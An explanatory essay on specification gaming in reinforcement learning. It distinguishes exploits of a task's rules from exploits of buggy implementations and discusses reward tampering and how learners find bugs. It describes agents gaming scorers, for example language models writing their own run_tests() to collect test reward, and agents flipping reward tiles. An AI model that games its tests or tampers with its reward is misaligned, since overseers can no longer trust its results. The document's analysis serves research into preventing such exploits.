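# Exploiting the rules versus exploiting the implementation in learned agents

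## Environments, scores and the two kinds of exploit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Evolutionary search tries out many candidate solutions, scores them and keeps varying the better ones. Both methods sometimes produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. This behaviour may exploit a loophole in the rules of the task, or a fault in the software or a quirk of the hardware that runs the task, such as an error in a physics simulator. It is not obvious whether an agent must know something about how its environment is built to find such a fault, or whether trial and error is enough.

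### Learning from a score

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action, a definition that also covers agents that see only part of the state.

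The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The agent is short-sighted when γ is close to 0 and values distant rewards nearly as much as immediate ones when γ is close to 1.

In a simple example, a simulated robot starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It can move left or right, and a wall closes the left end. Reaching square 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and all other moves give no reward. With γ = 0.9, going straight to square 5 takes three moves and gives a return of 0.9², or 0.81. A robot that first steps left and then turns round needs five moves and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

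A simple learning algorithm for this task keeps a table with an entry for each move from each square, estimating the return that follows. All entries start at zero and the robot moves at random. When it steps from square 4 to square 5, the entry for "right from 4" rises towards 1. On later runs the entry for "right from 3" rises towards 0.9, because that move leads to square 4, which has an entry approaching 1. The entry for "right from 2" eventually settles at 0.81. The robot increasingly takes the move with the highest entry, but still makes an occasional random move to try alternatives.

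Evolutionary search, applied to the same problem, tests complete policies. Each candidate is a list of four moves, one for each of squares 1 to 4, so there are sixteen possible candidates. The search runs a few of them, scores each by its return, drops the worst, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. It keeps no record of which squares the robot crossed or which move earned the reward. In larger problems, a neural network usually replaces the table or the list, but the score still guides the process.

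### The task and the program that runs it

The designers of the corridor intend it to have a wall, but the robot interacts only with a few lines of code. Suppose the code keeps the squares in a list and moves the robot left by subtracting one from its position in the list, and the programmer forgot to check for the wall. In some programming languages, including Python, the position before the start of a list refers to the last item, so stepping left from square 1 puts the robot on square 5 and gives it the reward. From square 2, this route takes two moves and returns 0.9, compared with 0.81 for the intended route. A robot that moves at random will find it in the first two moves of about one run in four, and from then on the table entries will favour it. An evolutionary search will also favour it once one of its candidates goes left from both square 2 and square 1.

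The intended environment is the set of states, moves and consequences that designers meant a task to have, whether or not they wrote them down. The implementation is the code, numerical methods, interfaces and hardware that run the environment and compute the score. The scorer is the part of the implementation that computes the reward, fitness or test result. Everything an agent learns from interaction comes from the implementation. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, human players bring common sense and physical intuition to a task and so respect limits that nobody programmed, while for an artificial agent only the limits in the program exist.

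### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but misses the outcome its designers wanted. Many researchers call this reward hacking. The paper treats the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so specification gaming covers both kinds of exploit.

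A rule exploit is an unintended way to score well that uses only moves and consequences that are part of the intended environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking task in which a robot arm was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. This is a rule exploit because designers of a stacking task expect that blocks can turn over.

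An implementation exploit is an unintended way to score well that depends on at least one state or consequence the intended environment does not contain. In one example, a bug in the simulator let a robot that was being trained to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Games provide well-known cases of both kinds of exploit. Circling for points in a boat race without finishing it is a rule exploit, while some of the tricks that hide-and-seek agents found in a physics engine are implementation exploits.

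### Learning with and without a model

The table method in the corridor is model-free. It learns from the rewards of the actions it tries and never predicts which square comes next. A model-based method would record where each move leads, or get this information from the designers, and then look ahead to work out a route. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system, and describes model-free algorithms as looking for good policies by trial and error alone.

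This does not settle whether an agent needs a "world model" to exploit a bug, because the phrase has several meanings and model-free agents may have a world model in some of them. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from predictors of a system's dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. Zhu also notes that even a policy can count as containing a model of the world. The question about bugs requires distinguishing three meanings.

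The claim could mean that the agent's learning algorithm must plan with a predictor of what its environment will do. Anyone can check whether an algorithm does this by looking at how it works. The table-based robot has no predictor and still learns to step left through the missing wall.

A weaker reading concerns the trained agent, whatever algorithm produced it. A policy or network may hold information about how the environment responds to actions even if nobody built a component to hold it. Even the robot's table holds a little of this information, since someone who knows that γ is 0.9 can infer from an entry of 0.81 that the reward is three moves away, though the table does not list the squares in between.

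Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained with a model-free algorithm to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each puzzle had four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers fitted simple linear classifiers to the network's internal activity and could predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box. The same kind of classifier did much worse when given only the board. The decoded pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network revised these routes when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the internal plan, the agent's moves followed the altered version. This is one network in one puzzle, but it shows that a model-free algorithm can produce an agent that plans.

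There is also a theoretical result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal together with the state, where a goal may be a chain of up to n sub-goals. They assume that the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They make no assumption about how the agent was trained. They then prove that, for n greater than 1, the agent's choices alone allow an observer to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

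√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals. A competent agent chooses the branch more likely to succeed, so its choices give information about the probabilities. If an event happens half the time and the agent performs optimally on chains of up to 51 sub-goals, the estimated probability is off by at most 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, partially observed environments, and less general agents, although the estimates from randomised agents are worse.

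It is less clear how far this applies to bugs. The theorem is about agents that are competent at many goals, and much of reinforcement learning trains an agent on a single score. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of the transition probabilities. The bound can also be too loose to be informative about rare events. If a glitch occurs once in a thousand attempts, the agent in the example above could be off by 0.006, six times the glitch's probability, so it might have learned nothing about it. Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show that an agent uses the information for planning, or establish what the agent can be said to know.

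On the most demanding reading, the agent must represent its environment as something built, for example as a game that runs on code which may contain bugs. This is implementation knowledge, and an agent can predict accurately without it. A model-based robot in the corridor could record that "left from 1" leads to square 5 and plan with that fact, but nothing in the entry would mark the move as a programming error or prompt a search for similar errors elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues similarly write that reinforcement learning algorithms do not distinguish between engaging with a simulation and exploiting artefacts of the software around it. They offer this as a comment on a case, not as an experimental result, but it fits how the algorithms work, since the update to the table uses only states, actions and rewards.

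The answer to the main question may therefore differ between readings. The corridor shows that an agent can exploit a bug with no planning and no knowledge of the implementation, at least when the bug is two moves from the start. Many bugs require a long, exact sequence of actions that random moves may practically never produce. An agent with a predictor, or one that has learned from human writing what software bugs are, might find such a bug far sooner, but this has to be tested empirically.

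### Why the distinction matters

For a designer, the two kinds of exploit have a common source. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem with a simulator bug is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers made a false assumption about the environment, often without noticing they had made one. They point out that the same could happen outside a simulator, where a system that optimises road traffic might find security vulnerabilities in the routing software that its designers never thought about.

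The two kinds of exploit still need different repairs. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed, which generally call for changing what the agent is rewarded for, and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained, which usually call for fixing bugs or enforcing limits that had been left implicit. They add that the categories overlap, because the reward and the environment define the task together. In the corridor, one extra line of code restores the wall. If the designers had instead given the reward at every arrival on square 5 and let the run continue, the robot would learn to step off that square and back on again, and debugging would not help. Moving from a simulator to a real machine also separates the two kinds. A robot cannot use a simulator bug to slide along a real floor, but flipping the Lego block would presumably earn the same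 reward with a real arm. The difference between a behaviour's performance in a simulator and its performance in the world is called the reality gap.

An exploit may also be evidence about the agent. If finding a bug required knowledge of the implementation, any agent that exploited one would have to have that knowledge, and developers could expect simpler learners not to exploit bugs. If trial and error is enough, any learner may find a bug, and the exploit alone indicates very little about what the agent represents. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how the agent found the exploit, which can't be inferred from a high score.

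There are four types of evidence about these exploits. Theoretical arguments show what a learner could find in principle. Case reports, like those in *AI Finds A Way* and its predecessor from evolutionary computation, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), show that exploits occur but not how often, because researchers collected them for being surprising. Controlled experiments can test causes by changing the simulator or the agent. Audits of benchmarks and systems in use give some idea of how often exploits occur.

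## Where the rules end and the implementation begins

Whether a behaviour is a rule exploit or an implementation exploit depends on what the intended environment contains, and designers rarely write that down in full. Computer security has the same difficulty, because calling something a bug assumes some idea of what the program should have done. Researchers in security, robotics and machine learning have drawn the line in different places, so they classify some cases differently.

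### Software as an emulator

The most exact definitions come from the study of software attacks. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* treats a program as an emulator that makes a general-purpose computer act like the machine its developer had in mind. This intended machine is a finite-state machine, with a finite set of states and fixed rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input. In practice it is "only implicitly specified". Dullien argues that defining a software flaw requires some idea of what the flawless version would have been, and the intended machine provides that idea.

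Two mappings connect the intended machine to the computer. The instantiation mapping takes a state of the intended machine and gives the set of computer states that can represent it. This set is often large, since a program can store the same list of passwords in many different arrangements of memory cells. The abstraction mapping takes a computer state and gives the intended state it represents. It is partial, because many computer states represent nothing in the intended machine.

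Dullien uses these mappings to divide the computer's states into three groups. A state is sane if the abstraction mapping gives it a meaning. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended change, such as when the program has written half of a new record. It must lead to the intended next state before the machine produces any output, whatever input arrives. All other states are weird. Dullien says programming errors are probably their most common source, but hardware faults and corrupted copies of a program can also cause them.

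A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running. It applies its normal operations to data they were not written for, and the result is in effect a new computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An attacker controls this machine by choosing its inputs. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that breaks one of the intended machine's security guarantees.

This applies to learned agents if the agent's actions replace the attacker's inputs and a high score that the designers did not intend replaces the broken guarantee. A rule exploit then stays in sane states and the transitory states between them, while an implementation exploit passes through at least one weird state. The definitions of the three groups of states do not depend on how anyone found the inputs, so a lucky random sequence counts as much as a planned one.

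This version misses some cases. Dullien analyses a small server that stores pairs of passwords and secrets, and lets an attacker flip a single bit of its memory. Flipping a bit in a stored password moves the computer from one sane state to another by a route that the intended machine does not have, without ever entering a weird state. In the simpler of Dullien's two versions of the server, the attacker gains almost nothing from this, because ordinary requests could produce the same change within 10,000 extra steps. In a game, however, an unintended jump between two legitimate positions can be worth a great deal. The definition of an implementation exploit therefore has to include unintended consequences as well as unintended states.

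### Three ways to score in a corridor

A longer version of the earlier corridor, with cells numbered 0 to 9, allows both kinds of exploit. The agent starts in cell 1, moves one cell left or right at each step, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Entering cell 9 gives a reward of 8 and ends the run. Cell 2 holds a coin that gives a reward of 1 when the agent enters and reappears when it leaves. As before, the code lacks the intended wall at the left end, so a step left from cell 0 gives index −1, which the code reads as cell 9.

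In the intended run, the agent walks right, collects the coin on its first move and reaches cell 9 on its eighth. The return is 1 + 8 × 0.9⁷, or 4.83.

The agent can also step on and off cell 2 forever, collecting a coin on every second move, for a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. This is a rule exploit because the designers chose to make the coin reappear, and the agent visits only cells they meant the corridor to have.

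Going left twice gives the highest return. The first move earns no reward and the second earns 8, so the return is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. This is an implementation exploit, because no move in the intended corridor leads from cell 0 to cell 9. The agent gets the same reward whether the program stores its position as −1 or converts −1 to 9 before storing it. In the first case, the computer is in a weird state, since no cell has that number. In the second, both positions are sane and only the jump between them is unintended.

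The designers could repair this corridor in several ways. The table gives the return from each behaviour after three possible repairs.

| Behaviour | Original corridor | Wall restored | Prize raised from 8 to 9 | Coin does not reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended run | 4.83 | 4.83 | 5.30 | 4.83 |
| Coin farming | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 1.00 |
| Going left twice | 7.20 | 0.00 | 8.10 | 7.20 |

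Restoring the wall removes the bug and leaves coin farming as the best policy. Raising the prize makes the intended run slightly better than coin farming, but it also makes the bug more valuable. The designers can remove the incentive to farm coins by changing either the reward or how the coin behaves.

### Classifying by the repair or by the location

The last point complicates Dharna and colleagues' division between flawed rewards and weakly constrained environments. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and in some borderline cases they classify a behaviour by how researchers fixed it. For example, agents in a StarCraft II benchmark learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's own AI then took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to a weakly constrained environment because the designers changed what happens at the boundary, but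 say it would have counted as hacking the reward if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

Classifying exploits by how designers fix them is practical for someone who maintains an environment, but it makes an exploit's category depend on a decision made after it occurs. Coin farming would be a reward problem if the designers raised the prize and an environment problem if they stopped the coin from reappearing, even though the agent's behavior was the same.

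The category of weak environments may also include more than implementation exploits. It includes a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips after researchers removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell, to see what other ways of moving would emerge. Dharna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to bugs in the physics engine but do not identify one, and a robot might be able to slide on its hips in a simulator that works correctly.

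Surveys of language models tend to classify by location instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four levels according to what the model exploits:

- surface features that tend to raise scores, such as length or flattery
- shortcuts in reasoning, such as a made-up derivation for a guessed answer
- weaknesses of the judge or reward model
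- the surrounding environment, including tools, logs and tests

The environment level covers exploits of software interfaces, which may depend on a bug. It also covers tricks with camera angles, where a robot can mislead an observer using only ordinary movements. The scheme helps developers see which component needs protection, but the rules may permit one exploit and not another at the same level.

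### Intention and reality as reference points

Dullien compares a program with what its developer intended, whereas roboticists who train controllers in simulation compare the simulation with the real robot. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, notes that a simulator can model only some of the ways a robot interacts with its surroundings. Jakobi calls the interactions that the builder chooses to model the base set. They might include how the wheels respond to motor signals or how an infrared sensor reacts to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulation that correspond to them are its base set aspects.

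A simulator must also return something in situations the builder did not model, so the builder fills the gaps with arbitrary values and processes. Jakobi calls these "implementation aspects", along with any other features that have no basis in reality but that a controller can come to depend on. A controller that relies only on base set aspects is "base set exclusive".

Jakobi gives the example of a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The programmer could make the simulated sensor return values across the whole interval, or always return 7. The interval is a base set aspect, while the pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect unless the real sensor follows the same pattern. A controller that learned to recognise the direction by a constant 7 would work in the simulator and probably fail on the robot. Jakobi warns that such artefacts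 can be hard to spot, because they are usually by-products of modelling something else.

The two reference points can lead to different answers. A builder may knowingly put arbitrary values into regions that are difficult to model, and these are implementation aspects even though the builder intended them. A controller that depends on them may do its task in the simulator exactly as the designers hoped, without any exploit, and the problem appears only on the real robot. Conversely, flipping a Lego block to raise its bottom face is a loophole, but it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the simulator. Jakobi's distinction doesn't apply to a video game with no physical counterpart.

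Failure on a real robot is therefore weak evidence of an implementation exploit. Jakobi adds that a simulation also models its base set inaccurately, so a controller that depends only on base set aspects can still fail if it can't tolerate small errors in them. Jakobi makes this tolerance a separate condition for successful transfer.

### Whether the line is principled

In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) object that Dullien's account depends on a machine that exists only in a programmer's head, and that it does not explain how this intended machine relates to the implementation. Their definition starts instead from a program in a high-level language in which every construct has a defined meaning, and a compiler that translates the program into a lower-level language. The program runs in a context, which may be other code or a source of inputs.

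Let V be a program, V↓ its compiled form and C[V] the program running in context C. A low-level context A is an exploit if there is no high-level context C for which the behaviour of C[V] corresponds to that of A[V↓]. In one example, a program asks for a user's number and looks up that user's record in a database. The compiled version accepts text instead of a number and pastes it into the query. An attacker who types "0 OR true" receives every user's record, which no number could have done in the original program.

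The same definition works for the corridor if the written rules replace the high-level program and the agent replaces the context. Under the rules, the best possible return is 5.26. No sequence of legal moves gives 7.2, so going left twice is an exploit in this sense. Coin farming is not, because the same moves have the same result under the rules. Deciding this requires the rules and a record of the run, not a guess at what the designers were thinking. This is the best argument that the distinction is principled. Vague intentions make it hard to establish the rules, but once somebody has fixed the rules, whether a run followed them is a matter of fact.

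Evaluators have to record more than the score. Paykin and colleagues compare programs' behaviours and ignore the mechanisms behind them. In one of their examples, an attacker tricks a program into printing its secret password by overfilling a piece of memory. They do not count this as an exploit, because the password is a constant and another legal program could print the same text. By the same reasoning, if evaluators compared only returns, a glitch would not count as an exploit when legal play could achieve the same return. An evaluator who also compared the sequence of positions would see any illegal jump.

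The main argument against a principled line is that somebody must choose which description serves as the rules, and the choice can change the answer. For example, index −1 normally wraps around in Python lists, so going left twice is ordinary behaviour if the Python program serves as the rules. In C, reading outside an array is undefined, which means the language allows any result. Paykin and colleagues note that compilers nearly always produce code that silently reads whatever is there. In that case, even the program's text does not determine what the environment contains.

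Krakovna and colleagues see simulator bugs as a failure of abstraction, which leads to a related objection. If the false assumption concerned a detail the designers never thought of, there may be no fact about whether the intended environment contained it. Krakovna and colleagues also place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say there is no objective way to separate them. This point concerns whether the designers would welcome a solution rather than whether the rules permit it, but it affects both kinds of exploit because each is by definition an unintended way to score well.

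These objections show that the distinction depends on how the environment is described and has gaps where the description doesn't cover a case, but they don't make it arbitrary elsewhere. Any reasonable description of a corridor with a wall at its left end rules out walking through that wall and arriving at the other end, and the designers would have said so if asked. A workable policy is to treat a question as settled if the designers would clearly have given one answer beforehand, and otherwise to report the case as undetermined.

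### Hard cases

**Unwritten rules.** Early versions of the hide-and-seek environment that Dharna and colleagues describe had no outer boundary, and hiders learned to run away forever behind a wall that they carried with them. The code contained no error in the usual sense. If the designers intended a bounded playground and forgot to build its edge, the agents had left the intended environment, and running away was an implementation exploit. If the designers never thought about an edge, the code is the only source of a rule about it, and running away was a legal move with an unwelcome result. It is unclear from the published account which is true, and the researchers' later decision to add walls is consistent with both.

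A game can follow its rules perfectly while the program that computes the reward is faulty. Dharna and colleagues report that in the dungeon game NetHack, a hallucination, which is a normal part of the game, made a monster look like the character the agent was supposed to find, and the reward program counted the monster as that character. Every move and event in the game was legitimate. But the designers presumably meant to reward only finding the real character, so the intended environment would not reward finding a lookalike.

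In the Lego task, by contrast, the designers chose a poor quantity to reward, the height of the block's bottom face, but the scorer measured it correctly. One way to classify such cases is to check whether the scorer computed what the designers had decided to reward. If it did, the behaviour is a rule exploit; otherwise it is an implementation exploit. This can be hard to determine when the scorer's code is the only record of what the designers decided.

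**Physical hardware.** A digital computer has a specification that its hardware can violate, for example that a stored bit changes only when the program writes to it. Dullien can therefore count hardware faults among the sources of weird states. An analogue circuit has a diagram of ideal components and connections, and the only level below the diagram is physics, which cannot malfunction. In one experiment, an evolved circuit that was supposed to generate a steady wave instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The diagram does not include signals arriving through the air, so relative to the diagram this is an implementation exploit.

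It is less clear what the experimenters meant to exclude. According to Dharna and colleagues, the experiment was meant to test whether evolution would use physical properties that engineers normally leave out of their models. On that account, stray effects on the board were part of the intended environment, but the neighbours' computers probably were not, since the experimenters wanted a self-contained timer. For hardware, the distinction only makes sense given a diagram and a statement of the conditions in which the device should work.

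### Reward tampering

Reward tampering, another category often discussed in AI safety, partly overlaps with implementation exploits. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. They divide it into two types. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function that computes the reward or the feedback that trains this function. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information that reaches the function.

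This definition classifies a behaviour by what the agent alters, regardless of whether the rules allow the alteration. Going left twice in the corridor is an implementation exploit without tampering, because the reward function and its inputs work as before and the agent reaches the prize by a route that should be impossible. Everitt and colleagues also give an example that combines an implementation exploit with tampering. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might be able to use this to set its own score.

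Tampering can also happen entirely within the rules. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One tile sets the reward for rocks and another sets the reward for diamonds. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, corrects the settings. An agent that maximises its observed reward will set both rewards to +1 and then push everything into the goal area. The tiles work exactly as they were built to, so the agent is tampering by exploiting the rules.

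Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can detect reward function tampering from a standard Markov decision process alone. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task and consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the grid, the two tiles are ordinary squares until somebody interprets them as part of the reward function and states which conditions the agent was supposed to respect.

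The same limitation applies to the line between rules and implementation. A complete table of the corridor's transitions would not show that the step from cell 0 to cell 9 is a bug, so an observer also needs a statement of what the designers intended.

### A test by rewriting

These definitions suggest a practical test of whether the behaviour would still score well in a new program written for the same rules. An evaluator writes down the rules, including how the agent earns reward, and a programmer who has not seen the original code builds a second version from this description. The evaluator then runs the trained agent in the new version without further training, since an agent that kept learning might find a different exploit.

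A rewritten version of the corridor would have a wall at its left end. The intended run would still return 4.83 and coin farming 5.26, so both follow the rules. An agent that goes left twice would stop at the wall and earn nothing, which identifies its behaviour as an implementation exploit. This rewrite test resembles the definition by Paykin and colleagues but is easier to carry out, because it requires running only one agent in one new program, while their definition requires that no legal context could reproduce the behaviour.

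The test can miss an exploit or suggest one where there is none. A second programmer may make the same mistake as the first, such as forgetting to check for negative positions when both work in Python, and the exploit then still works and looks like a legal move. An agent that was playing by the rules may also fail in the new version because its neural network is sensitive to slightly different colours on the screen or a small change in timing. The evaluator can partly control for this, at least in environments without randomness, by replaying the recorded moves instead of running the network and finding the step at which the two versions diverge. If they diverge at the move that earned the unexpected reward, a bug is a much more likely explanation than the network's sensitivity to such changes.

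For a physical device, the equivalent is a second copy built from the same diagram and tested in another room. The evolved circuit that relied on nearby computers would presumably fail there. Evaluators must decide separately how to treat resource limits, because every real program has finite memory. In another example from Paykin and colleagues, the high-level language has unlimited memory, so merely running out of memory on the real machine counts as an exploit. An evaluator who does not want that result has to include the memory limit in the rules.

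Two careful programmers may also implement the same rules in ways that let the behaviour succeed in one version and fail in the other. If neither has made a mistake, the written rules do not settle the case. In the hide-and-seek example, one programmer might add a boundary to the playground and the other might leave it open. The designers would then have to decide which they had meant.

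## What a learner needs in order to find a bug

The faulty corridor shows that trial and error can find a bug two moves from the start. More generally, a learner can find a bug this way if it reaches the bug while exploring and the reward comes soon and reliably enough to rival what its current behavior earns. Trial and error is much less likely to find exploits that take many steps without any sign of progress, or that allow only one attempt. To find those, an agent may need prediction or prior knowledge.

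### The learning rule

Q-learning is a standard version of the table method. Q(s, a) stands for the table's current estimate of the return after move a in cell s. Suppose the move earns a reward r and leads to cell s′. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The maximum is the highest entry for any move a′ from the new cell, or zero if the run has ended.

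The update contains no term for whether the designers meant the move to lead to s′. When the faulty corridor program takes the robot from cell 0 to cell 9 and gives a reward of 8, the learner treats this like a legitimate arrival from cell 8. Bista notes that, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes, tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values, which are the optimal values for the program that runs. Under those conditions, a learner in the faulty corridor is therefore guaranteed to learn the value of going left twice.

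At first all entries are zero and the robot moves at random from cell 1. The missing wall is two steps to its left and the goal is eight steps to its right. The probability that a fair random walk reaches a given end first is its starting distance from the other end divided by the total distance between the ends. For the missing wall this is 8/10, so the robot finds the bug before the goal in 80% of first runs. These runs last 16 moves on average.

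With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first trip through the wall raises the entry for "left from 0" from 0 to 4. The next time the robot steps left from cell 1, the entry for that move rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 4, or 1.8. With more visits, the two entries approach 8 and 7.2 and end up higher than the entries for moving right.

### Reaching the bug

Whether a learner finds an exploit depends partly on what it has already learned to do. The robot could also find the coin in cell 2 first and settle into collecting it repeatedly. If it now moves randomly only 10% of the time, and half of those moves go left, it goes left twice from cell 1 with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or about once in 400 visits to that cell. The first success raises "left from 0" only to 4, which is less than the 4.74 the robot expects from turning back to the coin. A second success raises the entry to 6, and the robot then prefers the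 bug.

Larger systems show the same dependence. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. In one of its two set-ups, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not show the function. A model could write its own version, and the scorer would run it. The reward was half a point for code that compiled, plus three points for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Like the Q-learning update, this formula does not distinguish between the two ways of passing.

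The training method sampled between 16 and 64 answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If a model cheats in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a cheating answer, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance. If one answer in a batch of 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 compile but fail, the cheat's reward is almost four standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers could make cheating dominant earlier, which they attribute to the better odds of discovering it.

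How often a model cheated before training did not determine how soon cheating took over. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where half their answers were cheats. Models reached that point sooner when they trained on easy problems first than with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers become rare once the hard problems arrive, so cheats compete with fewer of them.

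*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which models did not learn to exploit a biased scorer within the normal training time. The bias favored polite closing remarks in an instruction-following task and rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The researchers think the models rarely produced these features and so had little chance to learn that the scorer rewarded them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training for longer.

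### Soon enough and often enough

Reaching a bug once has no lasting effect if the reward comes too late. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from coin collecting is 5.26. A bug that gives a reward of 8 on the fourth move has a return of 5.83. If the same reward comes on the fifth move, the return is only 5.25, and the learner does better by collecting coins.

Delay also slows learning. The one-step update passes credit back only one move at a time, so the first success changes only the entry for the last move. Bista describes a remedy, eligibility traces, which spread each correction over recently visited states and shrink it by a fixed factor for each step back. If this factor is 0.81, a move made nine steps before the reward receives about 15% of the correction.

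The bug must also work again when the learner repeats the actions. Suppose the wall lets the robot through only some of the time and otherwise leaves it in cell 0, where it can try again. Pushing at the wall is then better than going for the coin if it works more than about 21% of the time. If a failed attempt ended the run with no reward, it would have to work more than 73% of the time. A glitch that depends on something the learner cannot observe or reproduce, such as the exact load on a processor, may yield a reward once and then do worse than an ordinary strategy.

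The three conditions (reachable, prompt and repeatable) concern the bug, the method of exploration and the alternatives. None of them requires the learner to have a model that predicts the environment. They apply in much the same way to evolutionary search, where a candidate has to contain the exploit by chance and score well enough for the search to keep it, including on any repeated tests.

### Long sequences

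Suppose a video game has a bug that requires one exact sequence of ten inputs, the controller offers 18 choices for each, and nothing happens until the last input. There are 18¹⁰ possible sequences, so a random one has about a 1 in 3.6 trillion chance of triggering the bug. At six attempts a second, finding it would take almost 19,000 years on average.

The problem is much easier if the score rises after each correct input and the learner keeps the inputs that have worked. Finding each correct input then takes 18 guesses on average, or 180 for all ten.

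| When the score rises | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Only after the tenth input | 3.57 trillion |
| After the fifth and tenth inputs | 3.78 million |
| After every second input | 1,620 |
| After every input | 180 |

A learner that never repeats a failed sequence saves only about half the work in the top row. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove a general version of this limit in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. For any reinforcement learning algorithm, there is an environment with A actions and T steps where the algorithm must try about half of the Aᵀ possible sequences before it has an even chance of finding the best policy. This includes algorithms that build a model. When only one sequence earns a reward and the others give no information about it, a learned predictor has no useful data to learn from, so the agent needs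 information from somewhere else.

Most environments are easier to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 standard test environments, including Atari games, and calculated the average total reward that follows each action if the agent plays randomly afterwards. In 104 of them, always choosing the action with the highest average was an optimal policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this work to more than 150 environments with random transitions.

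The corridor bug is easy to find by this standard, because a learner can work out the direction of the bug even from random play. Stepping left from cell 1 and then moving at random returns 5.63 on average, compared with 4.41 for stepping right. But with the ten-input sequence, random play after the first correct input still succeeds so rarely that a learner could not measure the difference that input makes.

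Laidlaw and colleagues summarise this difficulty in a quantity called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can evaluate the rest by random play. The effective horizon also predicts the effect of giving extra rewards along the way, or of starting from a policy trained on human play. Either change could help a learner find a bug it would otherwise miss. A language model's training on human text may help in a similar way.

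### Exploring without a reward

A long exploit may have visible stages even when no reward comes before the end. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a chain of 30 cells, only the last cell gives a reward, and each run allows 29 moves. The agent must then go right every time to reach the reward, and one that moves left or right at random will do so about once in 537 million runs. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses a similar chain to show that common methods that explore by adding random moves can need exponentially many runs.

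A learner can do far better if it treats untried moves as potentially valuable. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an optimistic learner that solves a chain of N states within N runs. It seeks out moves it has not tried because they might lead to reward, and each run resolves at least some of that uncertainty. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues combine this kind of exploration with neural networks in a model-free algorithm and report exponentially faster learning than with random moves alone.

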